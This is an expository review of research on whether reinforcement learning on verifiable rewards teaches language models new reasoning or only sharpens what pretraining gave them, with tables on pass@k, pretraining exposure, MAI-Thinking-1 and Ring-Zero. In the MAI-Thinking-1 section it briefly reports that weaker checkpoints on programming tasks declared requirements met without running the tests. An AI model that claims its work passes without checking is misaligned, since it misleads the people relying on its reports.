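Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts, if training concentrates on what already works. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, perhaps because the model now tries A's method on everything. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

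On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

The evidence that reinforcement learning adds little at 256 attempts is stronger than the evidence that it lowers scores. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, PPO and two others scored between 69.2% and 69.7% on the unseen Omni-MATH problems, against 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, all six scored slightly above the base model. The steady decline in the table comes from training a model for longer with one algorithm on the same 2,000 problems.

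DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which got supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, stayed well above its base model no matter how many attempts each had. In that comparison, training on new text extended what the model could do but reinforcement learning did not, as one would expect if abilities come mainly from exposure.

### Longer training and lucky answers

One reply is that most such runs are too short. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, as showing improvements on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models do badly on. Length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because pass@256 kept falling as training went on in Yue and colleagues' run. The choice of tasks may matter more, since Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96% of MATH-500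 within 256 attempts, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

Reinforcement learning took Sun and colleagues' model from solving none of their robot-sorting puzzles to solving nearly all of them, which by any practical definition extended what the model could do.

Another reply is that pass@k counts lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025), whose work Zhang and colleagues list as evidence of gains beyond pretraining, therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an answer as correct only if the reasoning behind it is also correct. If a base model reaches the right number in 10 of 256 attempts, but through faulty reasoning each time, its pass@256 on that problem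 is 1 and its CoT-Pass@256 is 0. Ordinary pass@k could therefore hide gains beyond pretraining, because it would count the base model as solving problems that only the trained model can solve with correct reasoning.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the answers themselves. On GSM8K, they took the problems that each model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model wrote at least one sound derivation for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes guess without any working, then did the same check. After they set aside one hard problem as ambiguous, the base model had sound reasoning on 5 of the remaining 6, and the trained model on 4 of 6.

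Six problems is a small sample, and guessing matters most on AIME. Still, the GSM8K check makes it unlikely that luck explains the base models' whole lead. The programming results also support this, because the starting models caught up when given more attempts, and a program that passes every test is rarely a lucky guess.

### A few changed tokens

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked for signs of sharpening inside individual answers. They had a base model answer MATH-500 questions, always choosing its most likely next token. At every position, they recorded which token the reward-trained version would have chosen after the same text. They did this for four pairs of Qwen models, using GRPO-trained versions in three pairs and a PPO-trained version in the fourth.

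The base and trained models in each pair differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens and ranked about second on average. The differences clustered where the base model had spread its probability over several continuations. Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among policies the base model already contains and does not teach it new capabilities.

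The researchers also let the base model write its answers and replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two differed. Accuracy matched the trained model's exactly, which was almost guaranteed because replacing every differing token reproduces the trained model's own answer. In a more informative version of the test, they used the trained model's choices only where the base model's uncertainty passed a threshold. Accuracy then matched the trained model's for one pair of models, came close for another and rose substantially for the other two. Replacing tokens with random alternatives did not help.

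A small number of choices therefore accounts for most of the gain, but the base model may not have been able to produce the resulting solutions. Suppose a solution depends on ten decisions, and the base model takes the right branch 20% of the time at each one. Every right branch is probably among its top five tokens, but the model takes all ten in only about one answer in ten million. A version trained to take them reliably would solve a problem that the base model practically never solved, using only tokens that the base model already ranked highly. Coverage theory also distinguishes likely tokens from likely answers.

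Unfamiliar tokens may also matter more than their rarity suggests. The paper's text says that no tokens fall outside the base model's five most likely choices, but its table shows that between 0.01% and 0.12% do. The highest figure is about one token in 830, so a long answer could easily contain one.

Akgül and colleagues then built ReasonMaxxer, a training method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. It samples a few hundred answers from the base model and adjusts the model only where it is uncertain about the next token, towards tokens that led to correct answers. They report that it matches or exceeds full reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks at about a thousandth of the cost. If this is right, sharpening is much cheaper than developers have assumed. But the method keeps only problems that the base model solves in some attempts and fails in others, so the results can't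 show what rewards might do for problems the base model never solves.

### One format crowds out the others

None of these comparisons can say how much exposure a model had, because Qwen's developers have not released its pretraining text. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained their own models from scratch on public data, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Nearly all the mixtures contained mathematical web pages and code. To these the researchers added solved problems from sets with recognisably different formats:

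| Set | Problems with solutions | Format | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Code | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code, in a different layout | Mixtral |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary language | Llama 3.1 |

The researchers then ran PPO on school maths problems from GSM8K and tracked the format of the answers. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three datasets initially used a mixture of formats. Within its first pass through the questions, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM-style code, and its accuracy rose fastest during that switch. By the end, pass@64 had fallen slightly. This looks like sharpening, and here the researchers could see which format the model was sharpening towards.

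A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model preserved some ordinary-language answers. Pass@1 ended up about the same and pass@64 no longer fell, so the loss of variety may be partly avoidable. But when Yue and colleagues added such a penalty to their GRPO run, pass@128 got much worse.

A format could come to dominate during reinforcement learning without being the most common or the most accurate at the start. In a mixture that repeated OpenMathInstruct1 four times, 62% of the base model's answers followed that dataset's format and 28% followed TinyGSM's, yet TinyGSM's became dominant. With eight repetitions, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM-style answers were still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant and the model finished with lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues treat this second outcome as a failure of the training. It also means that extra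 exposure to a worse way of answering can do lasting harm, even when rewards should favour the better one.

Model size also changed the outcome. Given the same three sets, the 1-billion-parameter model converged on ordinary language, even though it initially used that format least and was more accurate with TinyGSM code. It ended up more accurate than the small model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model could handle reasoning in words, while the small one needed the simpler code. Results about which exposure helps a small model may therefore not apply to a larger one.

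More exposure to a useful format increased the gains from reinforcement learning. When TinyGSM was repeated one, two, four or eight times in the small model's pretraining, the model with the most repetitions improved most under the same rewards and finished highest. The content of the pretraining data mattered as well as its format. On MATH-500, which is harder than the GSM8K problems used for rewards, 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 points, from roughly 34% to 44%. Those without it gained 4 or 5 points, from below 9%. OpenMathInstruct2 includes problems modelled on MATH, so the models pretrained on it had already been trained on problems similar to those in the test.

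### Problems with a known number of steps

Zhang and colleagues controlled the difficulty of the problems as well as the training text. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs in which each quantity depends on earlier ones. A problem might state that one town has three high schools and as many elementary schools, then ask for a total that takes several steps to calculate. They set the difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations required. The same graph can become a story about animals in zoos, teachers in schools or films at a festival.

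The models had 100 million parameters and were pretrained from scratch on 10 billion tokens of these problems with worked solutions. A program compared each solution with the original graph and counted an answer only if every required step and the final number were right. This meets the objection behind CoT-Pass@K, because a model got no credit for reaching the right number by luck.

In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the base model could solve nearly all of these problems, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of several difficulty ranges.

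On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. Training on easier problems, which the model had already mastered, did little to raise reward. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations also did little, presumably because correct answers were too rare. Zhang and colleagues use the term "edge of competence" for the productive range between these extremes.

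This resolves much of the dispute. The same algorithm sharpens a model's existing abilities on problems that pretraining covered and extends them to problems just beyond. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming that were probably common in Qwen's pretraining data, while the studies that found extension used tasks with little coverage in pretraining.

The model could solve harder problems after training on the edge range because it had already learned the individual operations. Including more of the hardest problems in pretraining always gave a better final model in these experiments, but the gain from reinforcement learning was largest with partial exposure. When about a fifth of the pretraining mixture came from the upper end of the range, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With much more, the base model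 was already better and reinforcement learning added less. A small gain from reinforcement learning can therefore result from either too little exposure in pretraining or plenty of it.

### From zoos to schools

Another experiment comes closest to measuring a minimum exposure. Pretraining included zoo problems of every length, from 2 to 20 operations, but school problems of only two operations. The researchers varied the share of school problems in the pretraining mixture, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on equal numbers of zoo and school problems, covering every length.

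At shares of 0% and 0.1% (about 10 million tokens), the models did not learn to solve longer school problems. At 1% (about 100 million tokens), they learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

No model had a share between 0.1% and 1%, so the results could reflect a sudden threshold somewhere in that range or a gradual improvement across it. The models with too little exposure did not earn more reward as training continued, though they might have with a longer run.

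The kind of exposure mattered as much as its share of the pretraining data. In a separate experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of the data but covered the full range from 2 to 20 operations.

| School problems in pretraining | Operations in them | Longer school problems after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Failed |
| 0.1% | 2 | Failed |
| 1% | 2 | Succeeded |
| 10% | 2 | Succeeded |
| 0.1% | 2 to 20 | Succeeded |

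In the last case, the model improved on school problems even when its reinforcement learning contained only zoo problems. A tenth of a percent was evidently enough when the text showed complete long solutions in the new setting, but not when it showed only the simplest steps. No single figure therefore applies to other training runs.

Exposure during reinforcement learning mattered too. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, the model made little progress on longer school problems if at most 1% of the reinforcement learning data was school problems. At 10%, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points, and increasing the share to 50% or 100% added little.

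These percentages measure exposure to basic skills in a particular setting, not exposure to verification or backtracking. The worked solutions define one quantity after another in the right order, with no doubtful results to recheck and no failed approaches to drop. The 1% figure therefore doesn't show how much backtracking a model needs in its training data. Gandhi and colleagues did add such habits, and 8.3 million tokens were enough, but their model was thirty times as large and could already do arithmetic.

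The setting is also more extreme than that of any commercial model. When the pretraining data had no school problems, it had no other text about schools either, so part of the model's difficulty may have been with the words. Web data covers nearly every everyday subject thousands of times, so a model trained on it is more likely to lack a specialised technique than vocabulary.

### Dividing a budget between text and rewards

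Mid-training offers another way to provide exposure, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning at equal cost. Learning to predict a token takes a forward pass through the network and a backward pass, which costs about twice as much. Reinforcement learning has to do the same for every token the model writes, and needs one more forward pass to write it and another to compare it with the reference model. That makes ten units of computation per token instead of six, so the cost of reinforcement learning in tokens of mid-training is

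$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \frac{10}{6}\, N \, r \, L = \frac{5}{3}\, N \, r \, L$$

Here N is the number of problems, r is the number of answers to each (six in these runs) and L is the maximum combined length of a problem and its answer (2,048 tokens). By this formula, 100 steps, each with 1,024 problems, take as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens, or about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the model.

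All the models started from the same pretraining on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Mid-training and reinforcement learning then both concentrated on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and only the split of the budget between them varied. Spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems in that range. The opposite split was better on the hardest problems, which had 15 to 20 operations. In the main comparison, combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

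At larger training budgets, the advantage partly disappeared. With the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although a mixture still gave the best pass@1. Extra text therefore seems to have saved computation and made the model more reliable. This favours the claim that exposure is necessary when the training budget is limited over the claim that it is strictly necessary, at least for a model that already knows the basic steps.

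### Reasoning data during pretraining or afterwards

The 100-million-parameter models are hundreds of times smaller than those people use, and they were trained on text very unlike web text. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a more realistic test in *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025). They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the mixture was reasoning data, made up of questions with worked answers. This data came from a large, varied collection for one model, a small collection of long, high-quality traces for another, and both collections for the third. All four models then received the same SFT on the small, high-quality collection.

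| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, high quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The averages fall because the tests after SFT were harder, so the gaps in the two columns are not directly comparable. But the models' order is clear, and fine-tuning didn't close the gap. Akter and colleagues also gave the model without reasoning data twice as much SFT, and it reached 34.0, still below the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data. They take this as proof that later training can't make up for a lack of early exposure. Doubling SFT is a limited test of that, since the other models saw 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, and they didn't try ten times as much SFT.

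The small high-quality set had surprisingly little effect in pretraining, perhaps because it was too small. Its 1.2 million examples would have to average over 160,000 tokens to fill 200 billion tokens without repetition, so the model presumably trained on the same examples many times.

Adding the small set to the large one made no difference to the average straight after pretraining, but after SFT the model trained on both was 4.3 points ahead of the one trained on only the large set. The researchers describe this as a latent effect of high-quality data, which fine-tuning unlocks. The gain may have a simpler explanation, because SFT used the same small set, so only the model pretrained on both had already been trained on those examples. Testing for a latent effect properly would require fine-tuning on a different set. *OctoThinker* gives some independent support for such an effect, since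 its mid-training also made a difference that showed up only after the next stage.

Finally, the researchers applied GRPO to the model with no reasoning data in pretraining and to the one with both collections. The model with both collections scored 18.7 points higher on average. It reached 45.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the other model. They conclude that the advantage of early exposure grows at every stage of training.

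Their scores don't bear this out for reinforcement learning. The paper reports the same tests before and after that stage, and averaging them by subject gives:

| Subject | Reasoning data in pretraining | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Mathematics | Both | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| Science | None | 35.8 | 35.3 |
| Science | Both | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Code | None | 10.5 | 13.2 |
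| Code | Both | 35.6 | 32.4 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the model that had seen reasoning data in pretraining, and it slightly improved the other model in mathematics and code. Nearly all of the final gap between them existed before reinforcement learning began. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning data in pretraining makes a better model, but not that it makes reinforcement learning work better. It also couldn't test the effect of a lack of exposure, because both models had already been trained on long reasoning traces during SFT.

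## Whether the behaviours are strictly necessary

A model that gained from reinforcement learning without any examples of verification and backtracking in its training text would refute the claim that these behaviours are strictly necessary. Among large models, the closest candidate is MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft's AI division described in June 2026. Its developers tried to keep its training data free of text written by language models, including the long reasoning traces that other developers now add.

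### A trillion-parameter model without borrowed traces

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a base model with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for any one token. The company pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens of code, web pages, PDFs, books and journals, with no synthetic text, then mid-trained it on another 3.55 trillion tokens from the same collection. Reinforcement learning then began from a checkpoint with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces".

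To keep model-written text out, Microsoft scored web pages with its own detector of AI-generated content. Staff also inspected sites by hand, and the company dropped whole domains that contained a lot of it. Microsoft used no public training datasets and excluded sites that host them, such as Hugging Face. Language models helped prepare some of the text, but they could only choose which passages to keep.

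Some reasoning traces probably remained in the pretraining data. Removing whole domains misses the occasional AI-written page on a site written mostly by people. The web pages run up to September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek published R1-Zero, when many reasoning traces were already online. Code made up 54.6% of the pretraining tokens. Microsoft lists filters for its GitHub data that catch files generated by build tools, but none that detect code or comments written by a language model. If one token in a million came from a reasoning trace, the model would have trained on 30 million such tokens. That is more than three times the amount of behaviour-rich text that greatly improved Llama's results on Countdown, although Llama trained on that text undiluted and just before reinforcement learning.

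Microsoft's finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 94.5% on AIME 2026. If Microsoft's account of the training is accurate, a developer can build a strong reasoning model without deliberately training its base on another model's reasoning. Outsiders can't check that account by searching the training data, because Microsoft doesn't disclose its full list of datasets.

### What people's own text contains

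Pretraining data that excludes reasoning written by models can still contain a lot of reasoning written by people. Microsoft's collection included 1.19 trillion tokens of GitHub pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and its record includes the problem it addresses, the reviewers' comments and the author's successive corrections. Where it could, Microsoft placed each comment directly after the correction it referred to. In many of these records, one person proposes a solution, another finds a fault in it and the first tries something different. The collection also included question-and-answer forums, tutorials and lecture notes.

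Mid-training made careful reasoning even more common. Microsoft raised the share of science and mathematics to 35% and filtered documents, mostly PDFs, for their reasoning. A document had to be technically correct, show at least intermediate depth of reasoning, and reach the level "analyse" on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to rank thinking from recalling facts upwards. Microsoft therefore selected for human-written reasoning, even though it excluded reasoning written by models.

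MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore good evidence against a narrow version of the strict claim, that a base model needs model-written traces. It can't refute the version about verification and backtracking, because its base model was almost certainly trained on a vast number of examples of both. How readily the base model produced these behaviours, though, depends more on their share of the training text than on their total number, and also on whether the problem resembles the contexts in which people check their work.

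### A run that starts from partial success

Microsoft AI used a modified version of GRPO with 128 answers per problem, and chose its problems by how often the current model solved them:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a problem. If fewer than 5% or more than 80% are correct, the problem is dropped for now.
2. Otherwise the model writes the full 128, and the problem counts only if between 10% and 80% are correct.

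With 128 answers, the lower limit means at least 13 correct ones. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time would almost never reach it, and one solved 5% of the time would do so about once in a hundred tries. At 10%, a problem gets through both filters a little under half the time. These limits are much stricter than only dropping problems with no correct answer.

Since the test uses the current model, a problem that fails it early can pass later. The developers had over five million science and mathematics questions, so training could move gradually from problems the model could sometimes solve to harder ones. This resembles the "edge of competence" in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, except that here the edge moves as the model improves. The test also means that the base model must have solved some of the questions fairly often before it received any reward. The run did not test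 whether rewards can produce reasoning in a model that has no initial success.

Two other choices gave rare behaviours a better chance than they had in R1-Zero's run. Each step could include up to 12,000 answers, compared with R1-Zero's 512. The developers also adjusted the cap on each update during training, loosening it when the model's word choices became too uniform so that the probability of less likely words could rise faster.

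Average scores on AIME 2025 and on hard programming problems rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling of training added about the same number of points. The curve spans more than one run, because when training collapsed or a better base model became available, the developers fine-tuned a mid-trained checkpoint on about a million of the model's own earlier traces and continued from there. After the first restart, the model had therefore been trained on reasoning traces, though only its own. Traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, as in Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiment.

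### An early answer and a late one

Microsoft published excerpts from weaker and stronger checkpoints working on the same problems. One problem, from AIME 2024, gives the function

$$f(x) = \frac{(x-18)(x-72)(x-98)(x-k)}{x}$$

and considers only positive x. There are three positive values of k for which the function reaches its minimum at exactly two points, and the task is to add them up. The answer is 240.

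The weak checkpoint guesses that the two points are a pair of numbers visible in the formula. Its first pair gives k = −8, which it rejects because k must be positive. It then tries other pairs and settles on k = 40, 152 and 512, and gives their sum, 704, as its final answer. Along the way it writes "Let's verify k = 40", and later "Wait" before it redoes an addition.

The strong checkpoint derives four candidates (8, 32, 200 and 512) and tests each one. It rejects 512 because one of the two points would be negative, and the function in this problem isn't defined for negative numbers. The same kind of check rules out −2 as a solution to √(x + 6) = x.

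The weak checkpoint already verifies and backtracks. It rejects −8 after checking it against a condition of the problem, then tries another pair. But its derivation is unsound, and it never checks whether 512 meets the condition on x. The strong checkpoint's checks are better targeted. In another pair of excerpts, the strong checkpoint returns to its argument about placing chips on a grid, writes "Wait, let's re-examine", and tries a one-by-one grid. The weak one makes a similar mistake and never returns to it. On programming tasks, weaker checkpoints reviewed their changes and declared the requirements met, while stronger ones ran the tests.

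Microsoft chose these excerpts to illustrate a contrast, so they can't show how common either kind of answer was. The weak checkpoint may also have had some reward training already. To know whether rewards created these habits or strengthened them, one would need to count how often the base model showed them under the same instructions before any reward training.

### Five behaviours in Ring-Zero

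Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, also applied rewards directly to a trillion-parameter base model, Ling-2.5-1T-Base. They did the same with a smaller model from the same family, with 104 billion parameters. They report that the large model spontaneously developed five behaviours:

- Self-verification: it substitutes results back into the problem or compares them with a known formula.
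- Parallel reasoning: it tries several methods in one answer and compares what they give.
- Structured formatting: it divides its work into numbered steps.
- Anthropomorphism: it writes remarks such as "brain fart" and "nailed it".
- Context anxiety: as an answer gets long, it gives up on the derivation and guesses.

Only the smaller model needed a hand-designed reward to bring out structured formatting and self-verification. The researchers take this as evidence that scale makes such interventions unnecessary.

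| Model | Training so far | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion | Rewards only | 71.2% | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| 104 billion | SFT on a reward-trained model's traces | 86.2% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| 1 trillion | Rewards only | 89.1% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| 1 trillion | SFT on its own shortened traces | 92.3% | 87.3% | 88.1% |
| 1 trillion | Further rewards | 93.5% | 91.6% | 92.5% |

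"Spontaneously" here means without example traces or a special reward for the behaviour, but the pretraining text may still have contained precedents. Tang and colleagues suggest that the emotional remarks come from internet forums and people's raw working. The same origin would explain a peculiar check in one of the published answers. While calculating the volume of liquid in a tank, the model writes "Looking up similar problems", as a student might, and then states a formula. It also does a real check by comparing the result with one it got by integration. If the wording of these habits came from human text, the model probably learned the habits themselves from that text too.

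The evidence consists of selected answers, with no comparison of how often each behaviour occurred before and after training. The researchers say the base model rarely writes step-by-step derivations because the tokens involved have very low probabilities. Those probabilities are still above zero, and the training method was designed for such tokens. Ordinary GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen past the cap, while their method continues to reinforce it to a limited degree. In tests on the smaller model, this reduced the share of groups with no correct answer much faster than GRPO did, but training was less stable. How much exposure a model needs therefore depends partly on the algorithm, as the calculation with different training rules also suggested.

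Some of the extra checking may also have been padding. In the first stage, every token counted equally in the update, so long correct answers had more influence than short ones. Answers kept growing even on easy questions that the model already solved at the first attempt. The researchers later had the model trim the shortest correct answers, removing what it judged redundant, including repeated verification, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, so at least some of the verification was evidently unnecessary.

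Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. The early rise differs from Yue and colleagues' results, in which the trained models did no better than their base models when given many attempts. But a base model that seldom works through a problem could improve at pass@1024 by learning to do so, without learning any new method. Tang and colleagues also regard pretraining as a firm upper limit, writing that "RL cannot magically invent" a concept or proof technique that is absent from the data.

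The comparison between the two sizes complicates the exposure explanation. If both models were pretrained on similar text, as models of one family usually are, the smaller one apparently learned less self-verification from it. Exposure determines what a model could learn, but its size affects how much of that appears in its answers. The smaller model also scored higher on AIME 2026 after SFT on traces, presumably from the larger model, than after its own reinforcement learning (78.0% versus 65.3%).

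### Can a reward for the final answer teach backtracking?

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (ICLR 2026) gives a more direct, theoretical argument that rewards can teach backtracking. It treats reasoning as finding a path through a graph of linked points, where some links lead towards the goal and others to dead ends. The paper compares a model fine-tuned on perfect shortest paths with one rewarded only for reaching the goal. It proves that the first doesn't learn to backtrack efficiently, while the second can, and that the first needs exponentially more computation to solve a problem.

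A toy example shows how backtracking can make an exponential difference. Suppose a path has 20 junctions, each with one correct turn and one dead end, and the model chooses at random. If it can't leave a dead end, it must choose correctly 20 times in a row, which takes about a million attempts on average. If it steps back from each dead end and takes the other turn, it needs an average of about two moves per junction, or 40 in all.

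It makes sense that perfect examples fail, because a shortest path never includes backing out of a dead end. Cai and colleagues similarly found that priming on flawless Countdown solutions can be worse than no priming.

Whether the behaviours are necessary depends on what the pretrained model can do at the start. The theorem concerns learning to backtrack *efficiently*, which is compatible with a model that already backtracks occasionally but badly. In the toy version, the model must sometimes reach the goal, because otherwise it never receives a reward, and it must sometimes step back from a dead end, because otherwise there is no instance of stepping back to reinforce. A model that steps back at random once in a hundred dead ends would meet both conditions. The theorem therefore supports the conclusion that a model doesn't have to be shown *good* backtracking, but it gives no reason to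 think that rewards can reinforce a move the model never makes.

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes an early run on retrosynthesis, the task of working out which reactions and ingredients would produce a given molecule. The model's measured success rose from zero without prior SFT on the task. However, it may have succeeded before training too rarely for the evaluation to detect, and the experiment tracked correct answers, not checks or changes of approach. For the final model, ether0, the developers added SFT on long reasoning traces before reinforcement learning to speed up learning. This is consistent with exposure saving time on a task that rewards could eventually teach without it.

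### The instruction in front of the problem

A model's behaviours also depend on the developer's instructions. The first stage of MAI-Thinking-1's training used R1-Zero's template, which includes an instruction to reason before answering. Such an instruction can make some behaviours more common without demonstrating them.

In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) tested what difference the instruction makes by training five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each with a different one. The instructions were to reason, to plan, to write code, to recall relevant knowledge, or to use examples that didn't exist. They trained each copy with GRPO on about 30,000 mathematics problems, with half of the reward for the correct answer and half for following the requested format. They also tried each instruction on the original model without the GRPO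 training. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests, one programming test and one graduate-level science test.

| Instruction | Instruction alone | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | – |
| Reason | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| Plan | 37.9% | 45.6% |
| Write code | 37.5% | 46.6% |
| Recall knowledge | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Use examples | 26.1% | 47.6% |

None of the five instructions raised the untrained model's average, but all of them led to gains once rewards were added. After training, the instruction to use non-existent examples scored slightly higher than the standard instruction to reason. Its low score before training comes mostly from the programming test, where the model produced no usable code. The exact ranking means little, because the trained models scored within four points of one another and one of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions.

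Taveekitworachai and colleagues also classified the trained models' answers, using Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours plus five styles matching the instructions, and found that each instruction produced a distinct pattern of behaviour. For this base model and these tests, several styles of working led to similar gains. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that one particular style is necessary, although all five models could still have been checking their work to some degree.

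The instruction also matters for measuring exposure, because a behaviour missing from a base model's unprompted answers may be easy to bring out with a prompt. The model must still have learned from text what "check your work" means. Under the plain gradient rule, an instruction that made a rare behaviour a hundred times more common would shorten the wait almost a hundredfold, as a large change in the training data might.

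This also weakens an early claim that rewards created a new behaviour. Xie and colleagues described phrases such as "let's re-check this step" as "absent in pre-training" and said they emerged only because the model was rewarded for correct answers. But they had asked the model to reason thoroughly, saw verification within ten steps of training, and started from Qwen, whose pretraining text is not public. They could observe only that such phrases became more common.

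### Random rewards and remembered questions

Two other possible explanations for the gap between Qwen and Llama do not involve checking or backtracking. The first comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), which reported that Qwen models can improve on mathematics tests even when the rewards are random or wrong.

This is stranger than it sounds. Suppose a coin flip decides each answer's reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the advantages in a group always add up to zero, and the coin treats every answer alike. Averaged over many flips, each answer's advantage is

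$$\mathbb{E}[A_i \mid \text{answers}] = 0$$

whether the answer is right or wrong. The basic update then has no consistent direction. A steady gain must come from something else in the procedure, such as the cap on each update, or from luck. Wrong labels are easier to understand, because an answer that matches a wrong label is at least finished and in a form that the checker can read, which many base models still have to learn.

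If Qwen improves even when rewards contain no information about correctness, its improvement under correct rewards is weaker evidence that those rewards reinforced good reasoning. Training may just have brought out an approach Qwen had already learned from text. That would support the general idea that earlier training determines which models gain, but it would not show that verification or backtracking in particular makes the difference.

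This objection applies much less to Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiments, because whatever lets Qwen benefit from random rewards can't explain a difference between two copies of Llama trained with the same correct rewards. On harder tasks, rewards don't automatically improve even Qwen, as Cai and colleagues' unprimed Sudoku run showed.

Large gains also occur outside the Qwen family. Kou and colleagues found that Mistral-Small-24B rose from 21.4% to 75.8% on MATH-500 after reward-only training, although its outputs hardly ever contained "wait". As with the Qwen bases, some of that gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected format.

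The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the pretraining text included test questions, perhaps with their answers. Wu and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A contaminated model may need only a little training to recall an answer from that text. Its score would then rise quickly under almost any reward, while a model from another family, pretrained without those questions, would seem unable to learn. The two explanations are compatible, since recall would also account for gains from faulty rewards.

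Contamination is a serious problem for comparisons on MATH-500, because its questions have been public for years. It is a much weaker explanation for results on tasks that models could not have memorised, such as Countdown, the robot-sorting puzzles from Sun and colleagues, and the generated problems from Zhang and colleagues.

Newer competitions also help test whether models are recalling memorised answers. AIME 2026 took place in February 2026, after Microsoft's cut-off dates for the web pages, PDFs and code used to train MAI-Thinking-1, though before the one for books and journals. Microsoft also removed questions that overlapped with its benchmarks from the reinforcement learning data. The model scored 94.5%, only 2.5 points below its AIME 2025 score. The trillion-parameter Ring model, after its first stage of reinforcement learning, scored slightly higher on the 2026 questions than on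 the 2025 ones. Memorised answers therefore can't explain most of these models' performance, though they may well explain part of the gains in older experiments on Qwen.

### Which reading survives

Gains from reinforcement learning do not strictly require earlier exposure to verification or backtracking. The clearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' tiny models, which were pretrained on generated text that contained no checking or backtracking. Reinforcement learning still taught them to solve longer and harder problems than before. Stray examples of these behaviours in web text cannot explain the gains, because the pretraining data included no web text.

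Those problems were long but had no dead ends, so a model that knew the individual steps and took them in the right order would reach the answer. The result leaves open whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to recover from wrong guesses if its pretraining text contained no examples of this. MAI-Thinking-1 and Ring can't settle the question because their base models were trained on too much text to rule out such examples. An experiment could test this by pretraining a model entirely on generated puzzles that have dead ends, showing only solutions that avoid them, and then counting how often the model backtracks during a long reinforcement learning run. Backtracking would probably appear eventually, so the practical question is how many million answers that would take.

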